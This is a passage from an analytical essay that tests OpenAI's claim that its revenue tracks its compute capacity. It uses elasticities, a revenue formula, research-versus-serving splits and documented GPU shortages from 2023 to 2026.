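Revenue per gigawatt stayed almost level, revenue per H100-equivalent fell by 41%, and revenue per dollar of cloud spending rose by 47%. Using the more exact run rate of $21.4 billion changes the 2025 figures to $11.3 billion per gigawatt and $12,300 per H100-equivalent, but the pattern stays the same.

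The gap between the gigawatt and chip rows comes from better hardware. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per megawatt rose by a factor of 1.8 over the two years. If OpenAI's revenue had grown in step with its computing power, its run rate would have been about $34 billion at the end of 2025. The shortfall is a little surprising, because OpenAI was shifting compute toward uses that bring in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that research and training took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and a larger share in 2024. That shift alone should have raised revenue per chip, so something else must have lowered it by more. Lower prices and heavier use by people who pay nothing are the obvious candidates.

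Revenue per dollar of cloud spending rose mostly because OpenAI paid less for each gigawatt of capacity, and only in minor part because it earned more from each one. If capacity grew by equal steps within each year, it averaged about 0.4 GW in 2024 and 1.25 GW in 2025. Recognized revenue per average gigawatt then rose 13%, from $9.3 billion to $10.5 billion, while cloud spending per average gigawatt fell from $17 billion to $13 billion.

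That conclusion depends on the 2024 bill, which may have been only $5.8 billion. In that case, revenue per dollar rises only from $0.64 to $0.80, and the cost of a gigawatt falls much less, from $14.5 billion to $13 billion.

### Elasticity

The elasticity of revenue with respect to compute is the percentage change in revenue that accompanies a 1% change in compute. An elasticity of 1 means that revenue doubles when compute doubles. Revenue grows more slowly than compute if the elasticity is below 1 and faster if it is above 1.

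Simple percentages are misleading for changes as large as OpenAI's, so the elasticity here is the logarithm of revenue's growth factor divided by the logarithm of compute's. Revenue grew by a factor of 10 and compute, measured in gigawatts, by a factor of 9.5, so the elasticity is ln 10 ÷ ln 9.5 = 2.303 ÷ 2.251, or 1.02.

| Measure of compute | Revenue growth | Compute growth | Elasticity | Revenue growth per doubling of compute |
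|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end gigawatts, 2023 to 2025 | 10 times | 9.5 times | 1.02 | 2.0 times |
| Year-end H100-equivalents, 2023 to 2025 | 10 times | 16.9 times | 0.81 | 1.8 times |
| Cloud spending, 2024 to 2025 | 3.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.44 | 2.7 times |

These elasticities are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Rounding in the gigawatt figures alone allows an elasticity between about 0.9 and 1.15. For H100-equivalents, Epoch's 90% range for 2025 gives 0.75 to 0.92. Reaching 1 requires combining the bottom of Epoch's range with the lowest starting revenue and the highest closing revenue. The spending elasticity comes from a single pair of years and drops to 1.22 with the smaller 2024 bill.

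The one-to-one match that Friar reports is therefore real, within rounding, but it is a match between revenue and electric power, the industry's usual unit for compute capacity. Customers buy answers rather than power, and the number of answers a gigawatt can produce rose considerably over these two years. If revenue followed the capacity to serve customers, as Friar writes, one would expect it to follow the measure closest to that capacity, but its relation to that measure is noticeably weaker than one to one.

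Benedict Evans objects that a one-to-one relation between capital spending and revenue is not a flywheel, and the strength of his objection also depends on the unit. His arithmetic is right in gigawatts, since each added gigawatt brought in about as much revenue as the one before. But OpenAI earned more revenue per dollar of cloud spending in 2025 than in 2024, as one would expect from a flywheel. This only partly answers Evans, because a year's rent for compute is not the same as the capital cost of a data center. Also, if most of the gain came from cheaper gigawatts, competitors renting from the same cloud companies could have benefited too.

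These elasticities also don't isolate the effect of compute on revenue. Economists estimating how sales respond to price try to hold everything else fixed, but between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI released better models, added products and changed its prices, while the public got used to chatbots. An elasticity of 1.02 means that revenue and power grew at nearly the same pace during this period, but it isn't an estimate of how much revenue OpenAI would gain by adding a gigawatt and changing nothing else.

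### What three yearly points can show

Friar's series has three annual points, and revenue and compute capacity each roughly tripled from one point to the next. This is slightly better evidence than a match between the first and last years alone, because it rules out a year in which one grew sharply while the other stayed flat.

It rules out little else, because any two quantities that grow exponentially will appear to track each other. If revenue and compute each grow at a steady rate, their logarithms both rise in a straight line over time. Plotting one logarithm against the other then also gives a straight line, even if the two quantities are unrelated. The slope of that line, which is the elasticity, is the ratio of the two growth rates.

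The correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a rising straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. It is 0.9999 for Friar's three pairs of compute and revenue figures, but this is weak evidence of a link because arbitrary rising numbers fit almost as well. Replacing the gigawatt figures with 1, 2 and 4 gives a correlation with revenue of 0.993, and replacing them with 1, 3 and 9 gives 0.9996.

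The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter, and OpenAI's revenue grew a little more than threefold. By Friar's reasoning, OpenAI's revenue followed the whole world's AI compute that year, even though other companies used more than 85% of it.

The correlation coefficient is thus nearly useless here, and the only useful information is in the growth rates. Revenue and power both grew about threefold a year, a match that needs explaining because revenue might have grown twofold or fivefold. Compute may have driven revenue, the company may have bought as much compute as its revenue allowed, or the match may be chance. Two steps of growth are too few to tell which explanation is right. Epoch AI similarly cautions that the evidence on compute alone is too thin for stable trendlines, and notes that Nvidia's AI sales jumped abruptly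 in 2023 before settling at about 70% growth a year. A trend fitted to the years of the jump would have greatly overestimated later sales.

A period when growth rates changed would test the argument better than more years of smooth growth, which would only add points to the same straight line. For example, if construction delays held back a large block of capacity for six months, and revenue growth slowed for those months and then caught up, that would be good evidence that compute had been the limit. If revenue kept growing at the same rate, that would be evidence against it. This test requires monthly or at least quarterly figures for both compute and revenue, but Friar published only year-end capacities for these years.

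## How compute produces revenue, and revenue produces compute

Yearly totals can't show whether OpenAI's compute drove its revenue, but one can work out how it would have. OpenAI can use a rented chip to answer paying customers, answer people who may pay later, or develop a better model. Some of these uses earn money much sooner than others, and some never earn any.

### The routes from compute to revenue

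Compute produces revenue most directly by serving paying customers. Software developers pay for each answer, but ChatGPT subscribers mostly pay a fixed monthly fee, so compute affects revenue from them only by making the service good enough that they join, stay or move to a more expensive plan. In September 2026, Friar wrote that people on individual ChatGPT plans send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. Someone who does this without changing plans needs roughly 50% more compute but pays nothing more.

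Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated from press reports that free users took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference compute in 2025. Paying users accounted for about $4.5 billion of the more than $8 billion spent on inference.

Compute for free users earns money if they later subscribe or see advertisements. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualized advertising revenue at $1 billion at the end of August, less than 200 days after launch. That is about a quarter of what serving free users cost in 2025, and the cost has probably risen since. Sevilla and colleagues thought ads could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year even without more users, so serving free users may yet pay for itself. But they estimate that OpenAI's video app Sora 2 used about $250 million of compute and earned very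 little. In December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that measures such as weekly users "require a second step to turn into revenue", according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026).

Research compute takes the longest to produce revenue. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 from about May to September 2024, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. OpenAI released the model to customers in February 2025, so the compute used to train it in 2024 could not earn revenue from it until the following year. Final training runs used less than half of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used more.

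A finished model also has little time to earn back its cost. Sevilla and colleagues write that GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, from August to December 2025, and that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. It is also unclear how much more customers will pay for a better model. A participant in Tremlett and Ord's discussion thread suggested that if AI replaces work paid by the hour, a model that can do tasks twice as long is worth twice as much per task, which wouldn't justify more than twice the compute. The participant thought this was too simple, and it probably is, but nobody in the thread offered a better measure.

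Research and inference also overlap. By August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labor, according to Friar. Running those agents is inference, but no customer pays for it.

### A formula for revenue from serving

Revenue from serving customers in a given year is a product of five factors:

revenue = capacity × paying share × utilization × output per gigawatt × price

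The unit of output is the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. AI companies usually charge developers per million tokens. The table lists a 2025 value for each factor.

| Factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Average compute in place during the year | 1.25 GW |
| Paying share | Fraction of capacity that serves paying customers | 0.28 |
| Utilization | Fraction of the time that this capacity is busy | 0.6 |
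| Output per gigawatt | Tokens that one fully busy gigawatt produces in a year | 12.4 quadrillion |
| Price | Average revenue per million tokens | $5 |

The average capacity assumes steady growth during the year. The paying share is the $4.5 billion spent on paying users divided by the year's $16.3 billion cloud bill. OpenAI has not published the last three factors, so their values are only illustrative. Multiplying the first four factors gives 2.6 quadrillion tokens, which at $5 per million bring in $13.0 billion, close to the $13.07 billion in OpenAI's accounts. Other values for the last three factors would fit equally well if their product were still about $37 billion a year per gigawatt serving paying customers.

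A subscriber's price per token is the monthly fee divided by the number of tokens they use, so someone who sends 50% more messages of the same length on the same plan pays a third less per token.

The formula holds whether compute or demand limits revenue, but added capacity affects utilization differently in each case. Suppose OpenAI's average capacity had been 1.5 GW instead of 1.25 GW. If customers had wanted more tokens than OpenAI could supply, it would have used the new chips as heavily as the old ones, and revenue would have risen by 20% to $15.6 billion. If customers already had all the tokens they wanted at that price, utilization would have dropped from 0.6 to 0.5 and revenue would have stayed at $13.0 billion. Friar's second premise, that compute was the limit, implies that utilization would have stayed at 0.6.

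Some idle time is unavoidable, because OpenAI needs enough chips for its busiest hours. A utilization of 0.6 could therefore mean plenty of spare capacity or almost none, depending on how unevenly requests arrive.

### What can change while gigawatts stay fixed

Four of the five factors can change without new capacity. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) explains how the company achieved the efficiency gains it reported in July.

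The 20% cut in serving costs came from rewriting kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chips. GPT‑5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did much of the rewriting. The gain of more than 15% in generating tokens came from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. When the draft is right, one pass through the large model yields several tokens. Sol ran hundreds of experiments to improve the small model. OpenAI also got better at spreading requests across its chips so that fewer sat idle. OpenAI says this reduced costs dramatically but gives no figure.

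If each token needs 20% less hardware time, the same hardware can produce 1.25 times as many tokens. Combined with the 15% gain, that becomes 1.25 × 1.15, or about 1.44 times as many. This is probably an upper estimate, since speculative decoding speeds up writing an answer but not reading the question. In the example above, 44% more output would raise revenue from $13.0 billion to $18.7 billion without any new gigawatts of compute, provided customers bought the extra tokens at the old price.

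New chips can have a similar effect. In September, Friar reported that Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom inference chip, produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at its peak as the commercial systems in the same tests. If OpenAI replaced a tenth of its serving capacity with Jalapeño and the advantage held in daily use, total output would rise by 5% to 9%. The tests used three public models and the chips' rated power, so the gain for a whole data center running OpenAI's own models could be quite different. OpenAI planned to begin deploying the chip by the end of 2026.

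Prices can change much more than efficiency does. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT‑5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, by 80%, and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Volume needed to keep revenue level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $1.00, now $0.20 | $6.00, now $1.20 | 5 times |
| Terra | $2.50, now $2.00 | $15.00, now $12.00 | 1.25 times |

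Input tokens are the text a customer sends, and output tokens are the text the model writes. OpenAI presented the price cuts as passing its efficiency gains on to customers. But the two gains with published figures lower the cost of a token by at most 30%, which is enough for Terra's price cut but far too little for Luna's. OpenAI must have had other savings on Luna or accepted a lower margin. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions growing pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If competition forced the cut, revenue per gigawatt could fall for reasons unrelated to how much compute OpenAI has.

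According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), subscription fees and usage allowances stayed the same, but work done with Luna and Terra now counts for less against the allowance, so subscribers can get more tokens for the same fee. OpenAI kept Sol's standard price and added a mode that is up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price, which raises revenue per token from customers who use it.

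Better software can also reduce the number of tokens OpenAI sells. In her July essay for OpenAI, Friar describes a test in which changes to the software around Sol nearly tripled its score while it used a sixth as many output tokens. A customer who pays by the token would pay much less for the same task. OpenAI earns more from such an improvement only if customers then give it far more work, or if it uses the freed chips to run something else it can sell.

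### How OpenAI divides its compute

The share of compute that produces revenue depends first on how much OpenAI keeps for research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training and about $2 billion on inference. For 2025, it estimates a roughly even split. Epoch AI groups research with training because it doesn't know how OpenAI separates them.

The even split for 2025 fits the reported bills, in which inference cost a little over $8 billion out of $16.3 billion. The leaked accounts suggest a smaller share for inference. According to Zitron, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development, $6.05 billion for cost of revenue and $0.53 billion for sales and marketing. If the last two are mostly inference, then inference made up about 38% of those payments. Sevilla and colleagues use 40% in one of their calculations.

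Applying these spending shares to Friar's year-end capacities gives a rough idea of how much compute served users:

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | 3.2 times |
| Research capacity | 0.43 GW | 0.95 GW | 2.2 times |
| Serving capacity | 0.17 GW | 0.95 GW | 5.5 times |
| Annualized revenue | $6 billion | $20 billion | 3.3 times |

Friar wrote that revenue and compute "followed the same curve", and described revenue as a measure of OpenAI's ability to serve customers. By this estimate, the capacity used to serve customers grew much faster than revenue. Total capacity grew in line with revenue only because it includes research capacity, which grew more slowly and produced no revenue directly.

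The figure of 5.5 is uncertain, because a dollar spent on research and a dollar spent on inference may not rent the same amount of power. If inference took 40% of compute in 2025, serving capacity grew 4.4 times. Sevilla and colleagues also cite a report that OpenAI spent $2.4 billion on inference and hosting in 2024. Using that figure as well lowers the growth to 3.9 times, which is still faster than revenue grew, but not much faster.

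With the central figures, annualized revenue per gigawatt of year-end serving capacity fell 40%, from $35 billion to $21 billion. The hardware also improved over that time, providing about 1.4 times as much computing power per megawatt at the end of 2025 as a year earlier. So the fall must have come from lower prices, lower utilization, models that need more computing per token, or a larger share of free use.

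Free use could explain most of it. Paying customers took about 28% of compute in 2025, or 0.52 GW of the year-end total. If nearly all of the $2 billion spent on inference in 2024 went to paying customers, the capacity serving them grew about 3.1 times, almost the same as revenue. If free users already took half in 2024, the capacity serving paying customers grew about six times. OpenAI hasn't published the 2024 split between free and paying users. Its sales and marketing costs rose from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion in 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had begun to include free users' compute in that figure. The increase may partly reflect rapid growth in free use, but the figure also includes advertising and sales staff.

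Friar could reasonably reply that total compute is the right measure because research produced the models that customers came for. The right comparison would then be between revenue and research compute from about a year earlier. But there are only two years of growth to compare, and compute roughly tripled in both, so the comparison can't show whether compute affects revenue immediately or after a delay.

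OpenAI can also change how it divides its research compute. It often refused requests for compute from researchers who didn't work on language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Teams working on images and video felt neglected because managers considered their projects less relevant to ChatGPT. Moving compute from these teams toward ChatGPT may raise revenue fairly soon but reduce what the teams produce later.

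### How revenue and forecasts produce compute

Even if OpenAI had spent all its recognized revenue on cloud computing, it would have covered only 54% of its cloud bill in 2024 and 80% in 2025. Investors paid the rest. Toby Ord's suggestion that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford therefore can't be literally true.

The claim that revenue pays for compute may still be right in a broader sense, because investors look at revenue when they decide how much to put in. Epoch AI writes that rapid revenue growth, and the funding that comes with it, allows OpenAI and Anthropic to secure more compute. A year of fast revenue growth can therefore pay for more compute than the revenue alone would buy. Investors can also fund compute because they expect future sales, and in that case capacity may grow well ahead of revenue.

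OpenAI decides how much compute it wants by forecasting demand, though its funds limit how much it can order. In July, Friar listed revenue among the evidence OpenAI uses when deciding to invest in compute, along with growth in users and workloads, commitments from companies, and utilization.

Good forecasting alone could produce the match OpenAI reports between compute and revenue. Suppose OpenAI expects demand to triple and orders three times the capacity. Demand then triples for unrelated reasons, and the new capacity is just enough to serve it, so compute and revenue rise together. Revenue would still only have tripled if OpenAI had ordered four times the capacity, and would have grown less if it had ordered twice the capacity. So compute can be necessary for growth even if adding more wouldn't increase growth, and a record of accurate forecasts would look the same whether or not it would.

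Constantin reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, nearly 20% below target. Misses like this are more informative than successes because they show the difference between the demand OpenAI planned for and the demand it got.

### Better models as a common cause

A better model can raise both revenue and compute, because customers buy more of it and investors and OpenAI's planners become more willing to pay for capacity. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 as demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products picked up. Capacity alone can't easily explain so sharp a rise, although it may also have grown that quarter.

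How much this weakens Friar's argument depends on why the models improved. If they improved mostly because of more training compute, then compute did drive the revenue, after a delay. If they improved mostly because of new methods, then better models would have raised both revenue and spending on compute, and the two would have risen together without either causing the other. Both surely contributed, and OpenAI's published figures don't separate their effects.

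Ord also doubts, on more technical grounds, that compute could drive revenue one for one. Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to predict how a model's error falls as its training compute grows. By the usual estimate, compute must double about 20 times to halve the error. Revenue then depends on how useful the improvement is, what competitors offer and how many new customers remain. Ord thinks it would be a fluke if all this combined into an exact one-to-one relation, and even stranger if the relation held as the industry shifted toward using more compute on each answer.

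This is a strong objection to a one-to-one relation between compute and revenue through research. It is much weaker for serving, where doubling the hardware doubles the number of answers and roughly doubles revenue if enough customers are waiting to buy at the same price. OpenAI was moving compute from research toward serving in 2025, so serving, where a one-to-one relation is plausible, was becoming more important.

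### Why early contracts don't settle the question

OpenAI orders much of its capacity years ahead, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation. If it signed for a data center in 2023 and the site opened in 2025, revenue in 2025 can't have caused the order. Unexpectedly high sales that year could pay for later capacity but couldn't make the site open sooner. To the extent that capacity is fixed in advance, a correlation between a year's capacity and its revenue is better evidence that compute affects revenue than it would be if OpenAI could add capacity at short notice.

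But the people who signed contracts in 2023 were trying to predict demand in 2025. Their orders reflected what they knew about demand, and much of that, such as ChatGPT's early success and the models then in development, also affected how much OpenAI sold two years later. Surprises in 2025 couldn't have influenced contracts signed that early, but anything OpenAI saw coming could have.

OpenAI also has some control over capacity after signing. Friar's essays describe flexible contracts, money released in stages as demand appears, and milestones that help determine when a project goes ahead. If OpenAI speeds up sites when sales are good and delays them when sales are poor, recent revenue affects capacity again. A company with enough money can also take over an existing data center. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The AI developer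 xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built the site for its own models. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user by September.

The most useful evidence would come from a change in capacity that had nothing to do with demand. One such change came in early 2025, when overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips. OpenAI's revenue in the first half of that year was $4.3 billion, slightly above the $4.2 billion expected from smooth growth, so there is no sign that the delays reduced it. But nobody has published how much of OpenAI's own capacity arrived late, and the company could have kept serving its customers by using chips meant for research.

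## Whether more compute would have brought faster growth

In her January essay, Friar wrote of the years from 2023 to 2025 that "more compute in these periods would have led to faster customer adoption and monetization". She didn't say how much faster, so her claim would be true even if extra compute had added only 1% to sales. To justify building on a huge scale, OpenAI needs the stronger claim that revenue would have grown roughly in proportion to the extra compute.

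Altman made a stronger claim on the Big Technology podcast a month before the essay, saying that with twice the compute, OpenAI would have about twice the revenue.

### Supply, demand and sales

A simple model shows what each claim requires:

sales = the smaller of demand and capacity

Demand is the amount of AI output that paying customers would buy at current prices. Capacity is the amount OpenAI can produce with the compute it sets aside for those customers. OpenAI is compute-constrained when demand is larger than capacity.

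Extra capacity can raise sales by no more than the amount of unmet demand. Suppose customers want 110 units and OpenAI can produce only 100. Adding capacity for 20 more units would raise sales from 100 to 110, and half of the new capacity would go unused. The size of the effect Friar describes therefore depends on how much paid demand was unmet, and OpenAI has not published a figure for that demand.

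The model treats OpenAI's products as fixed. More compute could also have raised demand by letting OpenAI finish better AI models sooner, though that revenue would have come later.

### What one more gigawatt would have earned

OpenAI's recognized revenue in 2025 was about $10.4 billion per gigawatt of average capacity ($13.0 billion divided by 1.25 GW). This is an average, but Friar's counterfactual concerns the marginal revenue that one more gigawatt would have added.

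The two can differ widely because paying customers used only about 28% of OpenAI's compute in 2025. That is 0.35 GW, which earned roughly $37 billion per gigawatt. The other 0.9 GW went to free users and research and earned little or nothing directly. Now suppose OpenAI had averaged 1.5 GW that year instead of 1.25 GW:

| Use of the extra 0.25 GW | Part sold to paying customers | Extra revenue | Extra revenue per added gigawatt |
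|---|---|---|---|
| All for paying customers, with plenty waiting | 0.25 GW | $9.3 billion | $37 billion |
| Same split as before, with plenty waiting | 0.07 GW | $2.6 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Same split as before, with few waiting | 0.02 GW | $0.7 billion | $3 billion |
| Same split as before, with nobody waiting | none | none | none |

In every row, average revenue before the new compute was added was $10.4 billion per gigawatt, while marginal revenue per gigawatt ranges from zero to $37 billion. The two are equal only in the second row, where OpenAI splits the new compute the same way as the old and customers buy their whole share at the old price. Friar's yearly figures are averages, so they can't show which row is closest to what happened.

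Revenue can also grow more slowly than compute if prices fall. If OpenAI had to cut its prices by 10% to sell 20% more output, revenue would rise by only 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), or about $1 billion. Existing customers would pay the lower prices too, so the added quarter of a gigawatt would increase revenue by about $4 billion per gigawatt.

Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's compute margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, rose from 52% at the end of 2024 to 70% in October 2025. A dollar of sales therefore required 48 cents of compute at the end of 2024 and 30 cents by October 2025, so the same spending could support 1.6 times the sales. Because serving paying customers was so profitable, OpenAI had a strong reason to serve them before anyone else.

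### Altman's doubling claim

Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Explains OpenAI’s Bet On Profitability* quotes Altman as saying in the mid-December 2025 interview that OpenAI is "so compute constrained, and it hits the revenue line so hard". He had made the point more mildly at the end of October, when, according to Ma, he acknowledged that revenue might fall short of forecasts if OpenAI couldn't get enough capacity.

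In the simple model, doubling compute doubles revenue only if unmet paid demand is as large as the demand OpenAI already serves. At the end of 2025, that meant another $20 billion a year. ChatGPT Plus, the standard paid plan, costs $20 a month, so $20 billion a year would require about 83 million more subscribers. OpenAI had fewer than a billion weekly users at the time and about 5% of them paid, so it had fewer than 50 million paying users. Developers and large companies could have supplied part of the $20 billion, but it is hard to believe that so many people were trying to buy and couldn't.

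If customers with $20 billion to spend had been waiting, OpenAI wouldn't have needed twice the compute to serve them. It could have roughly doubled its 2025 revenue with another 0.35 GW for paying customers, and it was using more than twice that amount for research and free users. Moving a tenth of a gigawatt to paying customers would have brought in $3.7 billion over a year. OpenAI didn't do this on a large scale, which suggests that it either was already serving most paid demand or valued research and free users more than the lost sales.

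OpenAI may well have valued them more. Altman was probably also counting products and models that OpenAI hadn't released, since he mentioned in the same answer "new kinds of businesses" that it had yet to launch. If so, doubling compute would also have raised demand. That makes the claim more plausible, but it then depends on how well the unreleased products would have sold, rather than on customers OpenAI was turning away.

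It is uncertain whether more compute would have brought OpenAI faster growth, as its video app Sora shows. OpenAI launched Sora 2 in the autumn of 2025, when it already said it was short of compute, and the app earned very little. Sora used roughly $250 million of compute, or about 0.02 GW for a year, which could have earned about $700 million if paying customers had been waiting for it. According to *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (Podcast Alpha, 2026), Altman said in July 2026 that OpenAI had dropped Sora to free compute for coding, although he thought the app would have been very successful.

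Altman also said people could reasonably worry if OpenAI had a lot of compute sitting around that it couldn't sell at a profit. Unsold compute would show that demand was the limit. But this test is easy to pass, because OpenAI can always use spare chips by giving them to its researchers or raising the limits for free users. Altman added that OpenAI had always been in a "compute deficit" and probably always would be. A deficit that persists however much compute a company has seems to reflect its ideas for using more chips more than unmet customer demand.

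### Whom OpenAI turned away

Documented cases of rationing are better evidence than interviews because they show OpenAI withholding something people wanted. The effect of rationing on revenue depends on whether those people were paying.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, first to developers and to subscribers on ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. According to Quartz, Altman wrote that the company had wanted to include Plus subscribers at once but was "out of GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models). Subscribers on the team and university plans also had to wait. TechSpot reported that the shortage was slowing ChatGPT's answers too. This is the clearest case for Friar's argument that compute drives revenue, because everyone on the waiting plans was a paying customer.

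The wait for GPT-4.5 was short, though, as OpenAI expected to start serving Plus subscribers the following week. Altman said wider access would need tens of thousands more GPUs (Slashdot, *OpenAI Sam Altman Says the Company Is 'Out of GPUs'*). If he meant 30,000 H100-class chips, that was about 8% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Plus subscribers kept paying their monthly fee in the meantime, so OpenAI lost revenue only from people who would have subscribed that week for GPT-4.5 or who canceled because they didn't get it. It may also have gained some from users who upgraded to Pro to get the model sooner.

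Keeping a feature on the most expensive plan is ambiguous evidence of a chip shortage, because a company with chips to spare might also do it to get people to upgrade. Altman's explanation is believable because it was embarrassing to give, and he added that this wasn't how OpenAI wanted to operate.

A month later, demand for a new image generator in ChatGPT overwhelmed the company as users made pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Two days after the launch, Altman wrote that "our GPUs are melting". Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs* that OpenAI introduced temporary limits, though Altman didn't say how large they were, and promised free users three images a day "soon".

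The limits affected both paying and free users. Only paying subscribers had the image tool at that point, according to Xataka On's *The Latest ChatGPT-Made Image Fever Is ‘Melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*, and OpenAI could delay or reject their requests. Free users had to wait for access, according to TechRadar's *‘Our GPUs are melting’*. That delay could even have increased revenue, since anyone who badly wanted a picture could subscribe. ChatGPT also kept gaining users. On 31 March, Altman wrote that it had added a million in the last hour, compared with a million in five days at launch, according to TechSpot.

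OpenAI met part of the surge by taking compute from research. Brockman later called this "sacrificing the future for the present" in a company video, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. His account confirms the shortage and shows how OpenAI protected its sales. With more compute that March, researchers would have kept their chips, and much of the benefit would have come later through better models rather than through subscriptions that spring.

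The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 is weaker evidence that paying customers could not get the service they wanted. The day after the launch, Altman announced that OpenAI would double the GPT-5 limits for Plus subscribers as it finished the rollout. In the same post, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Altman said that reaching everyone was taking a bit longer and called it a massive change at a big scale. Plus subscribers were therefore getting higher limits, while the people still waiting for the new model could have been on any plan. Altman also let Plus subscribers keep using the older GPT-4o after many users complained about losing it.

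Friar told CNBC on 20 August that demand was "voracious" and that keeping up with it was OpenAI's greatest challenge. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI Can't Get Enough Compute*, also reports her saying that Plus and Pro subscriptions were rising, and suggests that some people may have signed up to keep the older models. If so, OpenAI earned more by limiting those models to paying users than it would have by giving them to everyone.

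In October, Altman told the analyst Ben Thompson that it was "brutally difficult" to have enough infrastructure for the demand OpenAI was seeing. In the same conversation, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said he would like to pursue dozens of product ideas, but that OpenAI took on very few so that it could do them well. More chips wouldn't have removed that limit on management's attention.

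These episodes make it very likely that OpenAI was sometimes short of compute. But the two clear cases followed launches, and OpenAI described both as temporary. If paid demand had exceeded capacity by 20% for two months of the year but not in the other ten, enough compute to serve everyone would have raised the year's revenue by only about 3%, and much of the extra capacity would have earned no revenue after the surges.

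### Signs that demand was the limit

Friar conceded that capacity sometimes leads usage, which implies that the shortage was not constant. At those times, under the simple model, more capacity would bring no immediate gain. Her concession is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement a month earlier that OpenAI had always been short of compute. Both could be right if Friar meant capacity for customers and Altman meant capacity for everything OpenAI would like to do, but only a shortage of customer capacity directly limits sales.

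ChatGPT also grew more slowly in late 2025 than OpenAI had planned. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* reports that the company missed an internal target of one billion weekly users by the end of the year. The target was demanding. Fortune (2025) reported 700 million weekly users in August, so reaching one billion would have taken growth of about 43% in four and a half months. Missing the target does not show that growth had stopped, and Friar could still write in January that weekly and daily users were at all-time highs.

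A shortage of compute could have contributed to this, since slow answers and low usage limits give people a reason to leave. But The Decoder attributes it mainly to competition, including the rapid growth of Google's Gemini chatbot. It also reports that the subscriber cancellation rate had become a concern by the spring of 2026. Subscribers already had better access than free users, so their cancellations suggest weak demand more than a lack of chips.

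When Kantrowitz interviewed Altman for *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (2025), OpenAI was in an internal emergency, a "Code Red", after Google released its Gemini 3 model. Altman said that such alarms were fairly frequent and that Gemini 3 had not so far had the impact OpenAI feared, but that it had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's products and strategy. Extra chips would not immediately win back customers who left for a better rival product. However, a better rival also makes a shortage of compute more damaging, because customers whom OpenAI turns away can go elsewhere.

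The Information's *Code Red at OpenAI, Apple’s AI Talent Shakeup* (2025) discusses OpenAI's decision to give advertising and AI agents lower priority during the emergency. Advertising needs few extra chips, so a company that postpones it is limited by something other than compute, at least for a while.

Only a small share of users pay, so most people affected by a general shortage bring in no subscription revenue. Friar claims that more compute would have led to both faster adoption and faster monetization, but giving more to these users would have sped up adoption well before monetization. OpenAI began testing advertisements only in 2026, so in the years she describes, free users could bring in money mainly by becoming subscribers.

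Crouse reported in August 2025 that OpenAI expected $12.7 billion in revenue for the year. OpenAI booked slightly more, although it apparently ended the year with about a fifth less capacity than it had planned. This is only weak evidence against the doubling claim, because the planned and actual capacity figures may use different definitions and most of the missing compute was probably due too late in the year to add much revenue in 2025. OpenAI may also have already allowed for a shortage in its revenue forecast.

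Monthly revenue doesn't show an obvious slowdown either. OpenAI took in $1 billion in July 2025, almost exactly what it would have if revenue had grown steadily from its run rate at the end of 2024 to its run rate at the end of 2025. A severe compute shortage in the spring should have left July's revenue below that trend, unless the shortage lasted all year and reduced revenue throughout.

Friar's claim that more compute would have brought faster growth is probably true, since OpenAI turned paying customers away for short periods and more compute would have helped its research. There is little evidence that revenue would have grown nearly in proportion to compute, and most of that evidence comes from people who were raising money to buy compute.

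### Why OpenAI didn't simply raise prices

A company with more customers than it can serve can usually raise its prices until the extra customers drop out, and so earn more from the same capacity. Suppose demand is 20% above capacity and each 1% rise in price reduces demand by about 2%. Raising prices by 9.5% would then bring demand down to capacity and increase revenue by 9.5%.

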